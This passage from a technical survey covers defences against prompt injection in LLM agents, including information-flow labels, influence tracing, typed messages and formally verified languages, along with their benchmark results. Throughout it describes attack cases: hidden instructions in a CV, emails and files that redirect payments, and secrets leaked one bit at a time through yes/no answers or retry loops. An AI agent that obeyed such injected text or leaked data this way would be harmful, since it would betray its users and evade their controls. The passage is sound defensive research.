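where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. They checked the proof with the proof checker Lean. Computing M exactly is too slow for large models, so in practice they use a faster estimate.

In one example, an agent screens job applicants against a requirement of five years' experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript experience and has hidden an instruction in the CV to recommend them at a salary of $200,000. The agent follows the instruction. The method attributes 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

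The proof covers tiny changes to the numbers that represent the words, but an attacker replaces the words themselves. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that chooses between two words, the first with a score of 20u, where u is the input, and the second with a score of 0. At u = 1, the model is almost certain to choose the first word, and a small change in u has almost no effect (the gradient is about 4 × 10⁻⁸). At u = −1, it chooses the second word. The measured influence of u is therefore close to zero even though u determines which word the model chooses.

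The problem arises whenever a model is very confident, because F then approaches zero. Very confident outputs are common. For one in five outputs of the open model Qwen3-8B, the alternatives to the chosen tokens had an average combined probability below 1%. Xu and colleagues tested how often several methods ranked an input used in the output above an unused one. On the most confident outputs of four models, the geometric method succeeded 63–75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their own method, Sightline, succeeded 91–96% of the time.

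Measuring influence also does not show whether the influence is harmful, since a summary should depend on the text it summarises. Štorek and colleagues therefore give the most influential passages to another model, which allows or denies the tool call. On two sets of prompt injection attacks, a small model given only three passages performed as well as GPT-5.5 given the full record, at less than 1/81 of the cost.

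The method can also find attacks that a benchmark misses. In one AgentDojo run, an agent sent an email to the attacker's address without the text the attacker had asked for, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. The method attributed 31% of the influence on the address to the injection.

These tests measured how well the system recognised violations in recorded runs. Unlike RTBAS, the system does not rerun the agent without the passages it considers unimportant, so if it misses a harmful influence, the original call can go ahead.

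### Labels with a calibrated error rate

Xu and colleagues accept that any method that drops labels will sometimes be wrong, and design Sightline to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. They prove that in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, small changes to an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. But the amount of attention is not a reliable measure of influence, because a model can attend strongly to text it does not use and weakly to text that would have changed its answer had it been different.

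Sightline therefore uses a classifier trained on examples. Language models have many attention heads, units that each distribute attention in their own way. Sightline records how much each head attends to an input while the model produces its output. The classifier uses these figures to score how likely it is that the output used the input. Three language models supplied the correct answers for training and testing.

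The next step is to choose the score below which Sightline drops a label. Let α be the acceptable share of real influences that it misses. The researchers take n families of repositories and pick one input from each that did influence an output. They arrange the n scores in order and set the threshold at the k-th lowest, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋.

A new case from the same distribution scores below the threshold with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. For example, with 999 families and α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

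With α = 1%, Sightline removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The attention screener from RTBAS, calibrated the same way, removed 15–29%, and the geometric method removed at most 12%. Xu and colleagues wrote their own versions of both methods. They also had a language model invent plausible inputs for the programs, because they could not record real ones at this scale. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, and the geometric method took 7 to 14 times as long.

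The researchers also replayed AgentDojo attacks on a Qwen3-8B agent, with α = 5%. Sightline removed half the labels that came from inputs with no influence on the tool call. A policy like the one in Fides, which blocks consequential calls with an untrusted label, still stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With so few calls, the true share of attack calls that get through could be as high as about 8%.

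The calibration does not cover an attacker who writes text unlike the examples used to set the threshold. The limit is also an average over many calls, so it does not protect any particular call. When Sightline misses an influence, the output stays the same and only its label changes, so an attacker's address could pass as trusted.

A harness could avoid this by using Sightline's predictions to decide what to hide and then running the model again, as RTBAS does with its screeners. The second run matters when sources repeat the same text. If two untrusted web pages give the same account number, removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to matter when the pages are tested one at a time. Dropping both labels on that basis would make the number appear trusted, but if the harness also removed both pages and ran the model again, the model would no longer have the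 number.

### Tracing influence in logs

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for influence after an agent has finished. It reads the agent's logs and links untrusted inputs to later consequential tool calls. It looks for three kinds of link:

- **Rewritten content.** A web page tells an agent to include a confidential patient note in a memo but to reword it. NeuroTaint compares the meaning of the texts as well as their wording, so it can match the memo to its source.
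- **Changed decisions.** A search result tells an agent to send its findings to an attacker's website before doing anything else. The call need not repeat any of the attacker's text. NeuroTaint tests whether the agent would still have made the call if the search result had been harmless.
- **Stored content.** An agent saves a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint keeps a record of the source with the saved text, so the link survives the end of the first session.

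The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they wrote themselves. It found 93.5% of the links, and 92.1% of the links it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Fides. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the researchers wrote the scenarios around these three kinds of link, and because Fides does not try to establish whether a particular piece of text caused a call.

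NeuroTaint cannot stop an email that the agent has already sent, but it can help an investigator find the source of an attack or a gap in a policy. The five methods compare as follows:

| Method | What happens if it misses an influence | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | The new answer may lack information, but its label is correct | Supplies labels for a policy to enforce |
| RTBAS | The agent may lack information, but the label on its call is correct | Enforces a policy before each call |
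| Geometric Information Flow | A harmful call may run | Can allow or deny calls; tested on recorded runs |
| Sightline | The output may have too permissive a label | Supplies labels for a policy to enforce; tested on recorded runs |
| NeuroTaint | The link is missing from the audit | Audits only |

### Choosing what to label

All five methods require information about which inputs are secret or untrusted. Developers have to decide whether to attach that information to a whole website, a document, a message or something smaller.

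A web browser can identify a script's origin from the address it was loaded from, and a website's owner can restrict which addresses may supply scripts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that it is much harder to establish where an agent's instructions came from. A harness can identify which website a page came from, so it could treat Python's official documentation as more trustworthy than Stack Overflow, where members of the public write the answers. But a single website can contain text from many people. A shop's page may combine the shop's own description with reviews by strangers, and a label for the whole site would treat them alike.

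Labels on documents and messages are often the easiest to obtain because many companies already have them. Mail servers mark messages from outside, and office software can mark files as confidential. But these labels are too coarse for a colleague's email that quotes a stranger.

An email's sender field can be labeled separately from its subject and body. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the sender field could be trusted because its strict format leaves little room for an instruction. But an outsider still chooses the address they write from. If an agent sends a document to whoever wrote the latest message, a trusted label on that field would let the outsider choose the recipient.

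The geometric method labels every token, which helps to locate the exact passage that influenced a call. But a token carries no evidence of who wrote it, so its label must come from the message or document around it. Štorek and colleagues could find the hostile tokens in their experiments because the benchmarks listed the injected text. The AgentDojo tests of Fides had the same advantage.

Smaller units also make some methods need more computation, since there are more combinations to consider (16,384 for 14 documents). For most agents, a sensible choice is the smallest unit whose source the harness can identify without using a model. This is usually a field in an email and often the whole page on a website.

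## Typed messages between models and the limits of fixed formats

To write to a file, a program gives the kernel a number identifying the open file, the address of the data and its length. The kernel checks that the program opened the file for writing and that the address is in the program's own memory, then copies the bytes. Neither check involves reading the data, so its content cannot affect whether the kernel allows the write.

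Messages between models rarely have a fixed format. When a reader model summarises an email, it returns free text, and any planner that uses the summary to choose its next step has to interpret that text. Fides and CaMeL hide such text from the planner or restrict what the agent may do with it. Another approach lets the planner see the reader's answer but keeps it too small to hold an instruction.

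### Constrained decoding

A language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and ordinary software then picks one. In constrained decoding, the software first sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero, then picks from the rest.

Suppose the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", and a hostile email has led the reader to assign a probability of 90% to "Ignore", 6% to "yes" and 4% to "no". The software discards "Ignore" and rescales the others to 60% and 40%. The email may have changed which answer is more likely, but the planner can still only receive "yes" or "no".

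The same method can enforce longer formats, such as a record with named fields. The guarantee comes from the software that picks the tokens, so that software becomes part of the trusted computing base. If an outside company runs the model, the harness can check the format again when the answer arrives.

A record with named fields gives little protection if one of the fields accepts free text. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, split an email assistant into a reader agent that cannot send email and an acting agent that can. In some tests, the summary was in JSON, a common format for structured data, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of actions. They tested 649 attacks that had already succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini:

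| Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| One agent, JSON summaries | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents, free-text summaries | 2 (0.31%) |
| Two agents, JSON summaries | 0 |

Separating the agents helped far more than the JSON format did. Even in the design that stopped every attack, 63.7% of the summaries contained injected content, because the attacker's text could pass through the summary field. The acting agent received this content and did not act on it, so the result depends partly on that model's behaviour. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to survive summarising. They also chose attacks that had succeeded once, some of which would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence.

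### Types ordered by capacity

Costa and colleagues add a type to the labels in Fides. They order the types by capacity, which is how much information a value can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A bool is a yes or no, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. If the reader answers yes or no about an untrusted, public email, its answer gets the label ((U, public), bool). A policy can let an answer with this label influence a consequential action but block one labelled ((U, public), string).

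Accepting the answer is a form of endorsement, an authorised decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. A policy can also use types for declassification, an authorised release of secret data to someone the data's label excludes. For example, a policy might let an agent tell a customer whether an item is in stock without revealing the rest of the inventory.

When the task is to check three emails for a meeting request, the planner reveals only the reader's yes or no and passes the event's details to the calendar tool in a hidden variable. The planner could also ask the reader to choose whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email.

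Revealing even a yes or no to the planner makes its context untrusted, so the basic policy would block the calendar event unless the developer makes an exception for Boolean values. Costa and colleagues consider that exception reasonable because a single yes or no is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection. They left constrained decoding out of their published evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so Fides's results on that benchmark do not show how effective typed answers are.

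### Counting the bits

A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits:

| Message | Calculation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice among 8 options | log₂ 8 | 3 bits |
| A 16-digit number | log₂ 10¹⁶ | about 53.2 bits |

A 16-digit number, such as a payment card number, can be carried by 54 yes/no answers or 18 choices among 8 options. Suppose a policy allows an agent to publish yes/no answers about secret data because each one reveals only one bit. If the reader can see a card number while it processes 54 documents, hostile text in the documents could make it encode one bit of the number in each answer. The agent would then publish the whole number without breaking the policy.

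The types in Fides would not show this, because a join keeps the larger of two types instead of adding their capacities. Joining 54 bools still gives a bool, so limiting the information in each message does not limit the total over a task.

A harness could keep a running total of bits for each task. A limit of 10 bits would stop the card number from leaking in full, but it would also stop an honest agent from sorting 50 emails into two folders. A per-task total would not detect a leak spread over repeated runs.

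### One wrong answer

Limiting a channel's capacity reduces the number of different messages an attacker can send, but it does not ensure that those messages are true. Suppose an agent asks the reader whether an invoice matches an order, and pays the invoice if the answer is yes. An attacker who sends a false invoice needs to change only that one-bit answer to trigger the payment. A choice among eight colours for a calendar entry carries three bits but can do almost no harm.

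The possible harm depends on the worst action that any permitted answer can cause. A policy based only on type would treat the payment as safer than the choice of colour, so developers also need to consider what the planner will do with each answer. They might accept an untrusted yes for an action that is easy to undo, such as adding a calendar event, but require the user's approval for a payment.

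### Three agents with typed messages

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents whose planners need information from untrusted text. The model that reads this text may send the planner only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list the developer approved. It can also store free text in a variable that the planner cannot read.

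| Agent | Untrusted text | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Product reviews | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review: how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is |
| Calendar | Emails from the person the user wants to meet | A list of time slots that person has suggested |
| Bug fixing | A bug report | The kind of bug, the expected size of the fix, and the file, line numbers and role of each suspicious piece of code |

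The shopping agent uses the median of each score, which gives it some protection against false answers as well as injected instructions. One hostile review among many can move the median only slightly, but an attacker who writes more than half the reviews can control it. The calendar agent has no similar protection. The user's correspondent can choose any of the 63 hourly slots in a week, so each suggested time carries just under six bits.

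The bug-fixing agent uses free text that the bug report does not directly influence. A separate model receives the typed description and a clean copy of the code, and writes three possible plans. A judge model with access to the original report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one, so it can choose a bad plan but cannot add text to any of them. The agent that changes the code then receives the chosen plan and the typed description.

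No prompt injection succeeded against any of the three protected agents. Jacob and colleagues tested only one injected text for each agent, but the formats exclude any free-text instruction, however the attacker words it. The shopping tasks were difficult even for an unprotected agent using GPT-4o, which completed only 21.8% of 500 requests.

The formats can lose information that the task needs. For example, a user might write in a bug report that a shop should round prices up rather than down. The typed description can identify the line that rounds the price, but it has no field for the correct behaviour, so the agent has to infer that behaviour from the rest of the code.

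The paper excludes attacks that contain false information but no instruction. A hostile bug report could identify a working password check as the source of an error, and the agent might then weaken the check, even though every value in the description had the right type.

Numbers also need limits. An attacker could encode a sentence as a long number, with two digits for each letter, or as a long list of small numbers. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent the second method, but their definition of a whole number has no maximum. A harness should therefore check that each number is within a valid range, for example by rejecting a line number beyond the end of the file.

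### The argument that language resists typing

Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) argue in *Confused ChatGPT* that fixed formats cannot solve the general problem. They studied a ChatGPT feature that lets apps from outside developers take part in a conversation, where they all share one context. In tests on six models, text supplied by one app changed how the model used another.

Android apps also exchange messages, but these pass through the kernel. The kernel checks which app sent the message, which service should receive it, what operation it requests and how large it is. It then delivers the contents without interpreting them. In ChatGPT, apps communicate through free text, and the model has to read one app's text to decide what to ask of another.

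Wang and colleagues consider a safer design in which each app has its own context and a mediator checks whatever the app sends back. They argue that even this design could not match the kernel's guarantee. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Useful tasks need open-ended content, such as descriptions, explanations and advice.
2. Open-ended content can hold instructions, and no fixed rule can reliably distinguish these from ordinary information.
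3. A component that judges the content has to understand it, and anything it understands can influence it.
4. A check on free text therefore cannot be both informed about the content and immune to it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) starts from the observation that a useful agent lets untrusted content influence what it does. This is true of many tasks, but the component that reads the content need not be the one that chooses the actions. About four-fifths of AgentDojo's tasks are data-independent, so a planner can choose their actions without reading any untrusted text.

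The second step is convincing for unrestricted text. A hotel app might return a list of hotels in Osaka with a note that the user prefers Osaka. The same wording could be a helpful reminder or an attempt to redirect later searches, so a filter that removed every such note would also remove the useful ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also warns that an input can satisfy every formal requirement and still carry a hostile instruction.

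The third step needs more support than Wang and colleagues give it. They cite a proof that if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. The proof shows that the prompt exists, but an attacker also has to find it and fit it into something like a hotel listing.

They also cite an experiment in which no known defence reliably stopped a model from writing the word "purple". Ordinary software could enforce a ban on the word by searching the model's output for it. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on a model to follow a rule, but not against checking the form of its output.

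The conclusion still holds if "immune" means that no text can change the verdict. But changing a verdict does not necessarily give an attacker control of the system. If the checking model has no tools and can answer only "allow" or "refuse", the worst it can do is give the wrong answer. A harness can limit the damage further by using the model only to refuse actions that its fixed rules would otherwise permit. An attacker who deceives the model then cannot get approval for anything the fixed rules forbid, though they may block legitimate actions.

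### Passing text without reading it

The Android kernel is safe from the contents of messages, many of which contain free text, because it does not interpret them. An agent can similarly keep text in a variable, as Fides does, and give the planner only the variable's name.

This works when the planner only has to deliver, store or transform the text. It can forward a contract, save a recipe or send the Project X summary to the manager without reading any of them. But the planner has to know what the text says when its next action depends on details it could not list in advance, so the approach does not work in those cases.

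If the text goes to another agent with tools, that agent faces the same prompt injection the first one avoided. The label must therefore stay attached to the text so that the second harness treats the text as untrusted.

### Turning requests into typed programs

A type can restrict what an agent does as well as the answer it returns. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes its actions as a program in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it may have, such as reading a file or contacting a website. The paper's system, Elba, checks the program's type before running it and rejects any program with effects the developer has not allowed.

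For example, a developer might offer a calculator on a public website and require every program the model writes to have the type of a whole number. A user asks the calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. If the model writes a program that does both, Elba rejects it, because a program of that type can calculate but cannot delete anything.

Types can also record where a value came from. In another example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The function that fetches an entry from DBLP returns it as a `Trusted Bib`, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that type. The model's program can sort and filter the entries, but it cannot create a `Trusted Bib` itself.

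In a test of 100 such tasks, none of the 925 citations produced with Elba had invented details. An ordinary agent with a web search tool, also using Claude Sonnet 5, got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The type guarantees that each entry matches DBLP, but not that DBLP is correct or that the paper is relevant.

An Elba program can call the model again with data it has just read, and the model then writes the next part, whereas CaMeL needs the whole program in advance. The new part has to satisfy the same type or a stricter one, so reading a hostile page cannot give the agent more rights than it started with. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call models this way.

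Elba tracks labels with LIO, an existing Haskell library that updates a program's label as the program reads data. LIO checks most of its rules while the program runs rather than through the type checker. The main program can give an untrusted page to a sub-agent, receive the answer in sealed form, and pass it to a tool without reading it. Unlike Willison's reader model, the sub-agent may use tools if its label permits the action.

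Zhou and colleagues compared Elba with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when nobody attacked.

| Model | Elba, no policies | CaMeL, no policies | Elba, with policies | CaMeL, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 4 |

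With policies switched on, Elba completed more tasks than CaMeL with every model, but it lost more than 40% of the tasks it could complete without policies. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of typed programs, because the two systems enforced different policies. Elba also took about three times as long, mainly because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

All the models resisted every AgentDojo attack, even without policies. The researchers therefore simulated a model that always obeys an attacker. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing an attack, they removed the sub-agent's real task and left only the untrusted text. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 2,940 attacks succeeded, a result that does not depend on a model recognising hostile text.

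The policies again reduced the share of the user's tasks that the agents completed during these simulated attacks, from 67–76% to 40–48%. Typed programs therefore recover some tasks in which later steps depend on earlier results, but not those in which the policy forbids acting on what the agent has read. Someone also has to express the rules as types or labels, which raises the same difficulty as translating any other request into a formal policy.

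### Adding structure to prompts

LLMON, IBM's markup language for prompts, tags the parts of a prompt but leaves their text free-form. An `exec` block selects the instruction to run and the data to use. For example, a prompt might contain separate instructions to translate, summarise and count words, followed by a sentence. If the `exec` block selects counting, the model should count the words in the sentence even if the sentence contains a command.

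Hind and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts, each containing several instructions with one selected. They compared two ways of making models respect the structure. The first trained models on examples in LLMON. The second, masking, used the tags to find the unselected instructions and stopped the model's attention mechanism from using them. Another language model scored the answers.

| Method | Models | Score without the method | Score with the method |
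|---|---|---|---|
| Training on LLMON examples | Two models with about 3 billion parameters | 0.0% and 0.4% after ordinary instruction training | 84.0% and 83.4% |
| Masking, with no extra training | Three models with up to 8 billion parameters | 40.8–43.2% | 69.0–72.4% |

The training result is less dramatic than it looks. The models in the comparison scored low partly because they had never learned what an `exec` block means. The unselected instructions were also ordinary tasks that might distract a model, not attacks written to defeat the markup. The experiment shows that small models can learn to follow the tags, but it does not measure how often an attacker could make them ignore the tags.

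Masking can give a firmer guarantee, because a passage that the harness hides throughout the model's computation cannot affect the answer, whatever its wording. Masking is useful for choosing among a developer's own instructions or excluding a suspicious document completely.

But a model cannot summarise an email that is hidden from it. When the model has to read untrusted text, the tags can only mark the text as data, and the model must then not follow any instructions in it. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that training alone does not guarantee this. LLMON therefore helps most with prompts that contain several trusted instructions, and least with tasks such as the Project X summary, where the model has to read the attacker's email.

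### Following instructions in documentation

Documentation is difficult for all these methods because the user wants the agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote. For example, a user might ask an agent to connect the company's staff records to a new payroll service by following the service's online guide. The guide explains which requests to send, in what order and with which settings.

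A reader could return each step as a choice from a list only if the developer already knew the possible steps. A planner that has only the name of a variable containing the guide can save or forward the guide but cannot follow it. With LLMON, the developer could tell the model not to follow the guide by marking it as data, or to follow whatever it contains by marking it as an instruction.

As a compromise, the developer could let a sub-agent read the guide and write a typed program that can access only the staff records and the payroll service. A hostile guide could not then make the agent email the records to a stranger, but it could still make the agent add the attacker as an administrator of the payroll account if setting up the service requires permission to add administrators. That program would pass the type check because it uses only permitted operations.

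To prevent this, the harness would need a rule for deciding which of the guide's instructions to follow. Control-flow integrity is a partial equivalent for ordinary programs. It allows a running program to jump only to places that its code permits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that agents have no comparable policy. A program's permitted jumps can be worked out from its code before it runs, but the user in this example consults the guide because they do not know the correct steps.

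## Indirect leaks, authorised exceptions and formal proofs

An agent can reveal a secret through its choice of actions, even if no secret text leaves the system. Suppose a company keeps its progress reports secret and an agent runs this program:

```
report = read_report("Project X")
if "delayed" in report:
    post_publicly("Good morning")
```

The program includes the greeting in the public message only if the project is late. A competitor who knows the program can therefore tell whether the project is late by checking for the greeting, even though the message contains nothing from the report. This is an implicit flow, in which secret data affects a public result by determining which instructions run. In an explicit flow, the program would copy text from the report into the message.

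### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Noninterference rules out both kinds of flow. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*, as the requirement that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see. For a program P that always finishes and makes no random choices, let d₁ ≈ d₂ mean that two sets of data agree on everything public but may contain different secrets. P is noninterfering if

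d₁ ≈ d₂ implies P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂).

The three-line program fails this test, because changing the secret report changes the public output.

Costa and colleagues used a weaker property for confidentiality in Fides, called explicit secrecy. Take one run of the agent, and let g be the combined effect of its steps on the data. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

The steps in g stay fixed, so the definition ignores that a different secret might have led to different steps. When the three-line program posts its greeting, g posts "Good morning" whatever the report contains. The program therefore satisfies explicit secrecy despite the leak.

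Fides can leak in the same way. Its policy on recipients checks the labels on the data a call sends, but not the label on the decision to send it. Suppose the planner has stored a public web page in a variable and then reads a secret report. The policy still allows it to send the page to anyone, and whether it does can depend on the report.

Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive for agents because it would bar an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had used a tool that might read secrets. For example, an assistant that had read one private email could not then search the web for a restaurant. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, also settle for weaker guarantees.

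Fides is stricter about integrity, since it blocks a payment if an untrusted email could have influenced the decision to make it. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) credits Fides with a noninterference theorem for its own agent loop. That theorem appears to concern integrity, since the paper describes the confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy.

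### Two gaps in CaMeL

CaMeL, which runs a program that its planner wrote in advance, tries to track implicit flows. If a program sends an email inside a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter treats the email as dependent on that secret and blocks it. Garby and colleagues found two ways for information to leak despite this tracking.

One involves a branch that the program does not take. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described the problem in 1974, and a program like this one illustrates it:

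```
flag = True
result = True
if secret: flag = False
if flag: result = False
if result: post_publicly("Good morning")
```

CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program actually changes that variable. The labels therefore depend on the secret:

| `secret` | `flag` afterwards | `result` afterwards | Greeting posted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False, labelled secret | True, labelled public | Yes |
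| False | True, labelled public | False, labelled public | No |

When the secret is true, the program skips the line that would change `result`, so `result` keeps its public label. The value of `result` always equals the secret, yet the interpreter allows the program to post or not depending on that value.

The other gap is in the loop that reruns a failed program. CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels, but the loop around it is ordinary Python and does not. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, in which case the outcome reveals one bit of it. Most information flow systems accept a leak of one bit per run. But each new attempt in CaMeL starts with clean labels, so a series of attempts could reveal a long secret one bit at a time. To counter this, CaMeL censors the error messages that return to the planner, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough.

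An outsider cannot easily exploit either gap, because CaMeL's planner writes the program without reading the outsider's text. But the planner could write a vulnerable program by accident. For example, it might set `approved` to true, change it to false if the reader reports signs of fraud in an invoice, and pay if `approved` is still true. An attacker who deceived the reader into reporting no fraud would leave `approved` unchanged and still labelled as trusted, so the payment could appear to depend only on trusted data.

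### Conversations as part of a program

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to prevent such gaps. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions. Every value has a label, which in the simplest version marks it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current point in the program, recording what influenced the decision to reach it. The result of a conditional takes the label of the condition, whichever branch runs.

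An LLMbda program can also control its conversations with a language model:

- **Sending a prompt** adds it to the conversation and raises the conversation's label to cover the prompt.
- **Receiving a reply** gives the reply the conversation's label. If the reply is code, the interpreter can run it under that label.
- **Forking** runs one calculation on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
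- **Clearing** empties the conversation.

A programmer can use these operations to separate a planner from a reader. A function called `quarantine` forks the conversation, clears the copy and sends untrusted text to the model in that copy. The text never enters the main conversation, and the answer comes back labelled as untrusted. CaMeL and Fides build this separation into their architecture, whereas an LLMbda programmer can choose where to use it.

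An LLMbda program can change only the conversation in place, so only the conversation could leak information through a branch the program doesn't take. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false and then, only if a secret is true, tells it that x is true. The interpreter stops with an error before sending the second message. Raising the conversation's label would not be enough, because if the secret were false, the program would send no second message and the label would stay public.

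Two more operations connect labels to policies. `assert` stops the program unless a value's label is within a stated limit, so a payment tool can use it to refuse untrusted account numbers. `endorse` marks an untrusted value as trusted.

### The noninterference theorem

A language model's replies are partly random, so the theorem has to compare probabilities instead of single results. Consider an observer who can see only data up to a certain label, and two starting points that differ only in data the observer cannot see. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each result, as the observer sees it, from the two starting points. For every LLMbda program without endorsements, there is an ω such that

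μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω and the probabilities in ω add up to at most 1.

If both programs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω. The observer then sees the same probabilities whatever the secret is and learns nothing about it. If a program may stop at a failed check or run forever, its probabilities add up to less than 1, and the secret may affect the missing part. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting difference:

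Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2,

where Δ is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities, and div is the chance of not finishing. If one starting point always leads to a result and the other fails to do so 20% of the time, the difference is at most 10%.

The theorem also covers code that the model writes while the program runs, and it holds even if the model behaves badly. But it assumes that each reply comes from a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the conversation's text. A model service that remembered one conversation while answering another would violate this assumption. The theorem also requires all the agent's data to be inside the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation, since real tools act on outside systems.

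A second theorem covers programs that use `endorse`. Endorsements weaken the integrity guarantee, as intended, but they cannot help secrets reach a public result, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

Garby and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean and also wrote the interpreter in it. They proved that the interpreter's results have the probabilities used in the theorems. The proofs therefore apply to the program that runs the agent, except for the code that contacts the model over the network. CaMeL has no comparable proof.

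### Testing the language on banking tasks

To test LLMbda, Garby and colleagues used it to write an agent called Randori, whose planner writes a program before receiving any untrusted data. The first draft often contains mistakes, but an error message from the real account could expose the planner to untrusted text. The planner therefore tests its drafts on invented account data, then writes a final program for the real account. That program may include endorsements, for example to let the payment tool use an account number from a file.

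The researchers ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, and every combination of task and attack, three times. They also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. The totals differ because some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 432 of 432 |
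| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

Randori with endorsements let through two of 1,296 attacks while completing about as many tasks as CaMeL without checks. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner had endorsed the file's contents, so the attacker's payment went through.

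The completion rates for Randori and CaMeL are hard to compare. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain why, even when it could not endorse anything, it completed more tasks than CaMeL did with its checks on. There were also only 16 tasks, so the 95% confidence intervals extend 19 to 27 percentage points on either side of each completion rate.

The attacks are a weak test of how much the label checks contribute. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL without checks let through 1 attack in 240, about the same rate as Randori's 2 in 432. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that a program written for the user's task would not normally contain. Writing the program in advance should therefore stop those attacks without any label checks.

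Even so, two of those attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its checks off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool and used the file's text to select the branch. In effect, this recreated the ordinary agent loop inside the program, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the tool calls.

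### Limiting an endorsement

Some exceptions to information flow rules are unavoidable. The Project X summary may need to be declassified if the manager did not receive the original emails, and paying a bill means endorsing an account number that an outsider wrote.

LLMbda limits where an endorsement can take effect. If untrusted data influenced the decision to run a piece of code, the result of any endorsement in that code stays untrusted. An attacker who gets hostile code into the agent therefore cannot make data trusted just by including an endorsement in that code.

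This protection works only while the hostile data keeps its untrusted label. If the program has already endorsed the data, code built from it counts as trusted and can make further endorsements. Garby and colleagues suggest adding a permanent mark to every endorsed value and refusing to endorse a value that already has one. They have not yet defined or proved exactly what this guarantees.

They also describe a version that accepts only values from a fixed list, such as a set of email categories. The program has to endorse the value before checking it against the list, and release the trusted copy only if it matches. If the program checked first, the untrusted value would determine which branch ran, and endorsing it inside that branch would have no effect.

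Neither limit ensures that an account number in a file is the right one. No fixed list can contain every account a user might want to pay, and allowing only one endorsement can still let a wrong number through. Garby and colleagues justify the endorsement on the grounds that a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust that file.

### Asking a person

A person can use information that the labels don't contain, such as whether a manager should see a particular email. But Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests can cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. An attacker can also try to deceive the person directly. The tests of Prudentia and Progent do not show how often people make such mistakes, because the researchers fixed the user's answers in advance.

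### Asking a separate model

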